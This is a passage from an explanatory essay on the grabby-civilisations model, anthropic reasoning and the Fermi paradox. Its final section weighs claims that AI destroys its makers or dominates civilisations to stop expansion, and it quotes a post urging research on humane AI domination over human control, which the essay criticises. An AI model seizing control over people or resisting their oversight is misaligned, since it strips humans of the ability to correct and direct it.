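3. The remaining points are the grabby civilisations. The computer rescales their dates so that ours falls at a chosen place in the order, then repeats the calculation for other places.

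Hanson and colleagues estimate from these simulations that grabby civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, and that each will eventually hold between 10<sup>5</sup> and 3 × 10<sup>7</sup> galaxies. Most galaxies are small, and the Milky Way has about 1,000 times as many stars as the average one, so each civilisation would hold as many stars as 100 to 30,000 Milky Ways.

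If our descendants expand too, they should meet another grabby civilisation in about 200 million to 2 billion years. The range comes partly from uncertainty about n and expansion speed. The middle half of the simulated waits run from about 490 million to 2.2 billion years with n = 6 and half the speed of light, and from about 190 million to 880 million with n = 12 and three-quarters of the speed of light. If we stayed at home, others would take roughly twice as long to reach us, because they would cover the whole distance themselves.

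### Why the quiet ones must be rare too

Most civilisations may never become grabby. They might die out, lose interest in expansion or be unable to expand. Hanson and colleagues call these civilisations quiet, and define R as the number of civilisations that arise for each one that becomes grabby. If R is 100, a civilisation like ours has a 1 per cent chance of becoming grabby.

Since the model fixes how often grabby civilisations appear, R determines how many quiet ones there are. With n = 6 and expansion at nearly the speed of light, R must be more than 10,000 for us to expect that even one other civilisation has ever existed in the Milky Way. For us to expect one that is active now, R must be more than 10 million, even if quiet civilisations last a million years. At half the speed of light, these thresholds are eight and four times lower, respectively.

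It is therefore hard to be optimistic about both humanity's prospects and the number of other civilisations in the galaxy. When one of the researchers asked on Twitter about humanity's prospects, the median answer implied an R of about 2.5. If that were typical of civilisations, the expected number of others in the galaxy's whole history would be at most about 1/4,000. For the galaxy to contain many others, nearly all civilisations like ours would have to fail to expand or choose not to.

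The argument assumes that quiet and grabby civilisations begin the same way. It also depends on the estimated rate of grabby civilisations, so if that estimate is too low, quiet ones could be more common too.

### Is the Milky Way a problem?

One reader of Aaronson's post thought the absence of expanders in the Milky Way still needed an explanation. Light gets only slightly ahead of a civilisation's expansion front over such a short distance, and a civilisation has had billions of years to cross the galaxy.

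The selection effect partly explains why we see no expanders, because nobody could evolve independently in a galaxy that expanders had already filled. But if expanders usually appeared early in every galaxy, hardly any civilisation would evolve as late as ours. The grabby model avoids this problem because its expanders are very rare, arising in roughly one in a million galaxies. It therefore includes a local version of the "first" reply and requires a very large filter somewhere between dead matter and expansion. It adds that we could be first in our part of the universe while others have taken nearly half of the rest.

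### Small stars

The claim that we are early depends mostly on whether small stars can host life. Hanson and colleagues, citing Abraham Loeb, Rafael Batista and David Sloan (2016) among others, say that if stars of all sizes are equally habitable, most of the universe's habitable time lies around small stars and in the far future. But planets of small stars may be poor places for life, because many keep one side permanently facing the star and flares may strip away their atmospheres. If civilisations arise only around stars like the Sun, there will be no vast population of later ones.

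Hanson and colleagues tested a milder version of this objection by weighting stars by the cube of their mass, so that a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counted about a thousandth as much. This made little difference, because a planet that stays habitable 100 times as long is 10<sup>12</sup> times as likely to complete six hard steps, which easily outweighs a penalty of a thousand. The puzzle disappears only if small stars are practically ruled out. Hanson and colleagues think that would be premature, because life might take a different path from the one it took on Earth. For example, many planets are covered in ocean, where most of the suggested problems would hardly matter.

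That is a fair reason to keep small stars in the calculation, but nobody knows whether their planets can produce civilisations. If no planet stays habitable for more than 10 billion years, humans are still within roughly the earliest 10 per cent, assuming six hard steps. A one-in-ten coincidence is weak evidence that half the universe is occupied. If there were no hard steps, as Mills and colleagues suggest is possible, the power law that implies so many civilisations in the distant future no longer applies.

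The empty sky can't support the grabby model by itself, because we would see an empty sky if expanders spread fast or if there were none. The only observation that Hanson and colleagues offer as a reason to prefer the expanders is how early we appeared in the universe's history.

### What can we learn from our own date?

Even if most civilisations will arise after ours, people disagree about whether our early arrival should surprise us. The answer depends on how we should reason about our place among observers.

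Under the self-sampling assumption, we should reason as if we were a random draw from all the observers of some relevant kind, whenever they live. If a million civilisations will ever exist, a random one is unlikely to be among the first thousand. A theory that makes us one of the first thousand is therefore suspect, and one with a deadline that prevents most later civilisations from arising seems more plausible. Olson explicitly uses this assumption in his early estimates, and Hanson and colleagues rely on something very close to it when they treat our date as typical.

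This argument depends on a disputed choice of which observers to count. Olson counts civilisations at our stage that arise in untouched galaxies. Aaronson asks why we should leave out the inhabitants of the expanding regions, who could outnumber everyone else by trillions to one. If they count, we are still very untypical, even with the deadline. According to Aaronson, Hanson takes it as given that we have human experiences and explains the rest from there.

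The self-indication assumption, which Snyder-Beattie and colleagues rejected, favours possible universes with more observers in exactly our situation. Suppose one theory predicts ten civilisations that each find their galaxy untouched 13.8 billion years after the Big Bang, and another predicts 1,000. If the theories are otherwise equally plausible, the assumption makes the second 100 times as likely. Civilisations that arise a trillion years from now make no difference. Someone who accepts the assumption therefore has no reason to find our early arrival puzzling, and doesn't need a deadline to explain it.

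Such a person still has a reason to believe in expanders. Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, starts with a prior that gives equal weight to every order of magnitude of α. The self-indication assumption favours high values, because civilisations like ours should be common wherever expanders are, but very high values are still unlikely, because expanders would have left almost no room for us. Under his formula, expanders are equally likely to have taken any share of the universe, from none to all, so the average is a half. Hanson and colleagues reach a similar estimate by a different method.

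Olson also finds that the chance that at least one expander is visible is 1 − v<sup>3</sup>, where v is the expansion speed as a fraction of the speed of light. This is about 88 per cent at half the speed of light and 27 per cent at nine-tenths. If a perfect survey of the whole sky found none, his formulas would lower the average share taken to 11 per cent at the slower speed, but only to 42 per cent at the faster.

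Olson doesn't fully trust these results, and he calls the self-indication assumption the weakest link in his argument. The assumption turns almost complete ignorance about α into an estimate spanning about three orders of magnitude, and hardly anything else in the model affects the answer. He compares this to the "presumptuous philosopher", a thought experiment in which someone trusts the assumption so much that he keeps betting on a universe full of life even as experimental evidence against it accumulates.

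### Slower and less likely to expand

Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, asked what the self-indication assumption implies about v, the highest practical speed of expansion, and q, the chance that a civilisation at our stage ever expands between galaxies. They found that we should divide our prior probability for each value of v by v<sup>3</sup>, and for each value of q by q, then rescale the probabilities to sum to one.

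If v is at first equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, dividing by v<sup>3</sup> favours the lower speed by 729 to 1, making it 99.9 per cent likely. This is because slow expanders leave far more room for civilisations like ours. Similarly, if q is at first equally likely to be one in two or one in 1,000, the lower figure becomes 99.8 per cent likely.

Seeing no expanders partly reverses this, because slow ones should be easy to see. If a survey could detect every expander whose light has reached us, and found none, you would return exactly to your original opinion about their speed. So although Hanson and colleagues conclude from this evidence that expanders are fast, it gives someone who accepts the self-indication assumption no overall reason to think so. Olson and Ord don't estimate how close existing astronomical data come to a perfect survey.

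No survey result changes the estimate of q, the chance that a civilisation expands, which stays low until we manage to expand ourselves. Olson and Ord stress that a low q makes every independent obstacle to expansion more likely, including extinction. If q is the chance of surviving multiplied by the chance that survivors choose to expand, assuming a low q lowers the estimates of both. So even if we hope that civilisations stay home because they are content, the estimated chance that they survive still falls.

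They suggest testing the self-indication assumption against progress in spacecraft engineering. If the assumption is right, engineers should find fast, long-range spacecraft surprisingly difficult to build, and Breakthrough Starshot, a project aiming for a fifth of the speed of light, should run into trouble near that speed. If much higher speeds turn out to be practical, either the assumption or the model of expanders is wrong, and the pessimism about survival loses its support. But early difficulties would be weak evidence for the assumption, since new spacecraft often run into trouble.

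### Expansion is an assumption

None of these models derives expansion from a theory of minds. Hanson and colleagues make it part of the definition of a grabby civilisation and defend it in a few paragraphs. They point out that species, cultures and organisations on Earth have tended to spread into empty territory when they could, that selection favours those that do, and that it would be difficult to coordinate everyone to stop across such large distances. They accept that only a tiny fraction of civilisations may ever expand this way.

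A grabby civilisation has to keep spreading and make its territory look different, but it doesn't have to consume without limit. It could leave most of the starlight uncollected. Hanson and colleagues also consider that the differences may be too subtle for us to have noticed. In that case, we couldn't use the empty sky to infer how fast these civilisations expand, but astronomers might find long circular arcs where occupied regions meet untouched ones.

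Even if astronomers found such arcs, they would learn only that some civilisations expand. The grabby model estimates how often expanders appear, and that rate could be the same whether half of all advanced civilisations expand or only one in 10,000 does.

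## What does the silence say about artificial intelligence?

Astronomers have found no star or galaxy that an artificial intelligence has consumed. People have drawn four conflicting conclusions from this:

- AI does not tend to become an unbounded consumer, because we would see its work if it did.
- AI cannot be the Great Filter, even if it destroys its makers, because it would then expand in their place.
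- AI is the Great Filter, because it ends civilisations before they can settle other planets.
- AI takes control of civilisations and keeps them small.

How well the silence supports each of these depends mainly on how many civilisations have built advanced AI within reach of us.

### Extending the trend

The LessWrong post *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse* relies on two rules of thumb, that trends tend to continue and that humanity is not special. If AI kept growing, it would take over the Earth and eventually do things that astronomers could see from other stars. If that can happen here, it has probably happened in many other places. Yet no star has suddenly dimmed or brightened in a way that known physics can't explain, so the post concludes that something stops the growth first. Human energy use has grown about ten-million-fold, or seven orders of magnitude. The post expects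 it to reach a limit within the next five to seven, whereas matching the Sun's whole output would take 13.

Such a distant limit would be little comfort to people on Earth. The sunlight Earth absorbs is only about 6,000 times the energy humans use, so an AI could take over the whole planet long before it reached the limit. The post argues that an AI is unlikely to destroy humanity and then happen to stop before anyone far away could notice. But by the post's own figures, those two points are several orders of magnitude of energy use apart, and the AI could stop anywhere between them.

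One commenter objected that the silence is also evidence against civilisations having survived building AI, since survivors could have expanded too. Someone could equally argue that a few civilisations must have wanted to expand and that something, probably AI, destroyed them all. The commenter rejects both arguments because there may never have been any other civilisations.

### How far should the silence change our minds?

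A simple calculation shows how much that possibility matters. Suppose that N civilisations within range of us have built advanced AI, and that each had a probability e of yielding an expander, independently of the others. The chance that we see nothing is

(1 − e)<sup>N</sup>

Compare two hypotheses. On one, half of these civilisations yield expanders, and on the other only 1 per cent do. If there were 100 of them, the chances of silence are

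0.5<sup>100</sup> ≈ 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> and 0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37

The silence then favours the 1 per cent hypothesis by about 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 1, which all but rules out the other.

Now suppose there is an even chance that there were 100 such civilisations and that there were none. If there were none, silence is certain on both hypotheses. The overall chances of silence are therefore

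0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 8 × 10<sup>−31</sup> ≈ 0.50

if half yield expanders, and

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.37 ≈ 0.68

if 1 per cent do. The silence favours the lower rate by only about 1.4 to 1. Someone who started out undecided between the two hypotheses should now give the lower rate a 58 per cent chance. They should also raise the chance that there were no such civilisations from 50 to 85 per cent, which is a much bigger change.

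| Chance that there were 100 AI-building civilisations in range, rather than none | How strongly the silence favours 1 per cent over half |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5 × 10<sup>29</sup> to 1 |
| 99% | 37 to 1 |
| 90% | 4.3 to 1 |
| 50% | 1.4 to 1 |
| 10% | 1.04 to 1 |

Even a small chance that nobody was there makes the evidence much weaker. If that chance is z, the silence can never favour one hypothesis about AI over another by more than 1/z to 1. If z is 50 per cent, the silence can at most double the relative odds of a theory on which AI never expands. That value is not an extreme assumption, since before counting the silence, the ranges that Sandberg, Drexler and Ord chose gave a 52 per cent chance that we are now alone in the galaxy.

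The selection effect weakens the update further. The calculation assumes that we would be here to notice if an expander had arrived. But if expanders prevent later civilisations from evolving, the untouched Solar System favours neither hypothesis once we take our existence as given. Distant galaxies can still provide evidence, though very little if expanders travel at nearly the speed of light.

### Can AI be the Great Filter?

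AI can be extremely dangerous without being the Great Filter. If a machine killed its makers and then took over the galaxy, it would still have completed every step on Hanson's list, from dead matter to visible expansion, so nothing would have been filtered out.

Katja Grace (2010) goes further in *SIA says AI is no big threat*, arguing that the silence makes this kind of AI less likely. If AI is about to grow explosively and take over the reachable universe, ours must be the first civilisation to get this far in roughly the whole region from which light could have reached us, because an earlier one would already have transformed our surroundings. The entire filter would then lie behind us. But the silence implies that the total filter is large, and since we don't know how it is divided between past and future, we should raise our estimates of both parts. A large filter ahead of us would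 make such a takeover unlikely.

Her argument is much stronger for someone who accepts the self-indication assumption (the SIA of her title), which favours theories with more observers in our situation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that there is an even chance of 100 other civilisations and of none, and that the first expander prevents all later civilisations from arising. In the case with 100 others, if half of AI-building civilisations produce expanders, an average of only two reach our stage before one of them takes over. If 1 per cent do, about 64 reach it. Averaging in the case where we are alone gives expected numbers of 1.5 and 32. The assumption therefore favours the lower rate by about 22 to 1, compared with 1.4 to 1 in the simple calculation.

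Grace concludes that humans are less likely than we thought either to colonise space peacefully or to unleash an AI that colonises it "horribly". This is less reassuring than her title suggests, because her argument makes only the AIs that go on to expand less likely. The assumption makes a large filter ahead of us more likely, and an AI that killed everyone and then broke down would be part of such a filter.

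Advanced machines could simulate vast numbers of people who believe they live on Earth before powerful AI arrives. The assumption also favours theories in which this happens, because they contain far more people who seem to be in our situation. Anyone who uses the assumption to dismiss powerful AI has to explain why it doesn't instead show that powerful AI already exists and is simulating us.

Grace points out that under the rival self-sampling assumption, which treats us as randomly chosen observers, the answer depends on whether AIs count as observers. If they do, we should strongly expect no AI takeover, because a takeover would fill the universe with machine minds and make us implausibly early. If only humans count, we should strongly expect a takeover. This follows from the doomsday argument, which says that we are unlikely to be among the first small fraction of all the humans who will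 ever live, so there are probably not many more to come.

### Machines that die with their makers

The astronomer Michael Garrett (2024), in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*, proposes that AI filters civilisations out. He thinks AI advances much faster than space travel, because software can improve almost without physical constraints, while rockets need energy and materials and must survive in space. Most civilisations would therefore face superintelligence while they still lived on a single planet, where one disaster could end them. He suggests that they typically last 100 to 200 years as communicating civilisations.

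He then uses the Drake equation. He puts the three astronomical factors at about 0.1 when multiplied together, and gives the three factors for life, intelligence and technology an optimistic combined value of 0.1. That leaves

N ≈ 0.01 × L

where L is the lifetime of a communicating civilisation in years. With L between 100 and 200, there are only one or two such civilisations in the galaxy at any time, so it is no surprise that radio searches have found none.

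But short lifetimes don't explain the absence of expanders. Garrett's figures imply one new civilisation every century. If that rate had held for 10 billion years, the Milky Way would have had 100 million civilisations. For at least even odds that none of them produced an expander, each must have had no more than about a one-in-140-million chance of doing so. Nearly all the AIs that destroyed their makers would also have had to die out or remain in their home systems.

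Garrett describes two ways for AI to end a civilisation. In one, rival groups build AI into their weapons, and its rapid decisions escalate a conflict into a nuclear war that destroys the people and the machines. Such a war could be part of the Great Filter only if the survivors never recovered. If rebuilding took 10,000 years, a planet could have 100 more attempts in a million years, and all of them would have to fail.

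In Garrett's other scenario, a superintelligence decides that its makers are a nuisance and kills them, perhaps with an engineered virus. Garrett gives no reason why the machine would then die as well. He says that a post-biological civilisation would be especially well suited to space and could spread through the galaxy. He takes the absence of civilisations that use whole stars or galaxies as further evidence of a filter, but a superintelligence that outlived its makers might well build such a civilisation.

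The proposal needs a reason for the machines to fail too. A commenter on another LessWrong post suggests that societies of AIs might destroy themselves, and everything around them, through internal conflict or technological accidents. That is possible, since a superintelligence could build something it couldn't control. But it would have to happen almost every time, before the machines had sent a working probe to another star.

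### Machines that keep everyone small

That other post, *The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* (2026), has the AI survive and prevent expansion. It argues as follows:

1. A civilisation needs enormous amounts of computing to build a large space industry.
2. Once it has that much computing, economic competition pushes it to build AI with general, human-like abilities. This pays off sooner than expanding into space.
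3. Biological beings like us would not hold back from expansion for long on their own.
4. The sky is nevertheless quiet. Unless we are the first, something must stop civilisations at about the stage where they have advanced AI.
5. The AI itself is the best candidate, provided that it has enough power to impose its decision on everyone.

The post calls this a "large-footprint filter" because it stops civilisations from growing large without necessarily destroying them. An AI could do this by eradicating its makers and choosing to stay small itself, by persuading them all to stay small, or by forcing them to. The post considers force the most likely, because persuasion would have to work on everybody for ever, while eradication requires an AI that wants to remove its makers but doesn't want their resources. If an AI considered unlimited expansion dangerous, immoral or likely to corrupt its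 values, suppressing expansion would be the natural choice.

A powerful AI would help to explain why no company or religious sect ever leaves for other stars, because it could forbid expansion, while Popov's rational advisers could only make it unattractive. But a commenter points out that we don't see large AI civilisations either, so whether AIs dominate their makers is a separate question from whether they expand. The reply in the thread is that if AIs didn't dominate, the silence would require both them and their makers to stay small, whereas a single ruler with stable preferences explains it with fewer assumptions.

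But as with Bostrom's singletons, every civilisation's AI would still have to make the same choice. If there were 100 civilisations, each AI would need about a 99.3 per cent chance of choosing a small footprint for there to be an even chance of silence. The post gives reasons why an AI might choose restraint, but it doesn't explain why nearly all of them would, even though extra resources would help with almost any goal.

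In *Artificial versus Biological Intelligence in the Cosmos*, De Visscher (2020) describes AIs that stay unnoticed without coercing anyone. They avoid sending detectable signals because signals waste resources, and they take no interest in us. When two AIs meet, they merge to gain each other's intelligence, so none is left to behave differently. But an AI that cared so much about waste would have a reason to collect the starlight now escaping into space, and doing so would make it visible.

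De Visscher supports the proposal by running the Drake equation many thousands of times with randomly chosen factors, once for biological civilisations and once for AI. Building an AI counts as an extra hurdle, but AIs have a median lifetime of a million years, compared with 1,000 for biological civilisations. AI dominates the Milky Way in 48 per cent of the runs, biological intelligence dominates in 16 per cent, and the galaxy is empty in 36 per cent. These runs exclude the possibility that life begins so rarely that only a universe much larger than the visible one would be likely to contain any. De Visscher excludes it because nobody could test it. In another set of runs that allowed for much rarer life, the galaxy was empty about 95 per cent of the time.

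*The Fermi Paradox Implies Domination* also recommends a change in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The post says that researchers who want AI to leave humans in control should bear a heavy burden of proof, and that making AI's domination humane may be a more realistic aim. This is drastic advice to base on the silence. The post accepts that humanity might be first, but says the arguments for this are too weak to make it the default assumption. Even if it isn't the default, the possibility weakens the evidence from the silence. If there is a 50 per cent chance that nobody else in range built AI, the silence can favour a theory of AI restraint by no more than two to one.

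### Should we slow AI down or speed it up?

In *Extraterrestrial Artificial Intelligence*, the economist Wim Naudé (2023) worries more about alien AI than about our own. He expects any advanced civilisation we meet to be artificial, and gives two reasons why it might attack. One is the dark forest hypothesis, named after a novel by Liu Cixin, which holds that civilisations hide because anyone who finds them might destroy them. The other is competition for resources, which gives an AI a reason to take the Solar System before humans can expand.

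Naudé presents the dark forest as a game. Humanity decides whether to broadcast a signal, and an alien civilisation that receives it can reply, stay silent or strike. A strike gives humanity a payoff of −1 and the aliens a small gain from removing a possible future threat. Every other outcome is worth zero to both. Since the aliens do best by striking when they receive a signal, humanity does best by not broadcasting.

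This result depends on replies never bringing a benefit and strikes carrying no risk. Suppose an attack might reveal the attackers' position to a third civilisation that would then destroy them, for a payoff of −1. If the gain from striking is 0.01, the attack is worthwhile only when the chance of exposure is below about 1 per cent. Naudé mentions the danger of exposure but leaves it out of the payoffs. His two reasons for an attack would also lead us to observe different things, since a civilisation that hides has to leave its neighbourhood looking natural, while one that races to take resources will probably be visible.

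He also considers whether our own AI could be the Great Filter, using a formula from Vilhelm Verendel and Olle Häggström. The expected number of civilisations that colonise galaxies is

Npq

where N is now the number of planets on which life could start, p is the chance that such a planet produces intelligence like ours, and q is the chance that this intelligence goes on to colonise its galaxy. Since N is very large, the silence suggests that p or q is tiny. Naudé treats the possibility that AI makes q tiny as a reason to take its dangers seriously. But the silence can't show that q is small if p might be small enough to explain it alone.

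Naudé suggests developing AI faster, because humanity may need it to detect alien AIs and defend itself against them. Garrett draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same silence and calls for strict global regulation of AI.

The timescales are a reason for caution in developing AI. Naudé cites an estimate by Hanson that we should meet an expanding civilisation in about 500 million years. If its arrival were equally likely at any time in that period, the chance of it coming in a given century would be one in 5 million. Delaying AI by a century would then be worthwhile if it reduced the chance of a fatal accident with our own AI by more than one in 5 million. A hostile civilisation might already be much closer, but if its technology were millions of years ahead of ours, losing a century of progress would hardly matter.

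### If nobody else has tried

The silence is strong evidence for any of these three claims only if many civilisations have reached our stage: that AI rarely becomes an unbounded consumer, that it destroys civilisations, or that it keeps them small. The second claim also requires the AI to destroy itself or stop, and the third requires almost every AI to choose restraint. The point that an expanding AI can't be the Great Filter requires none of these assumptions, because it follows from the filter's definition.

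If we are the first civilisation in range, nobody else here has built an AI, and the sky would look the same whether AI always destroyed its makers or never did. Someone who thought AI had a 10 per cent chance of destroying humanity should therefore not change that estimate on learning that we were first. To improve it, they would have to study how AI systems behave, how well people can control them, and what their developers are likely to do. If we were first and did build an unbounded consumer, there would also be no older civilisation in range to stop it.
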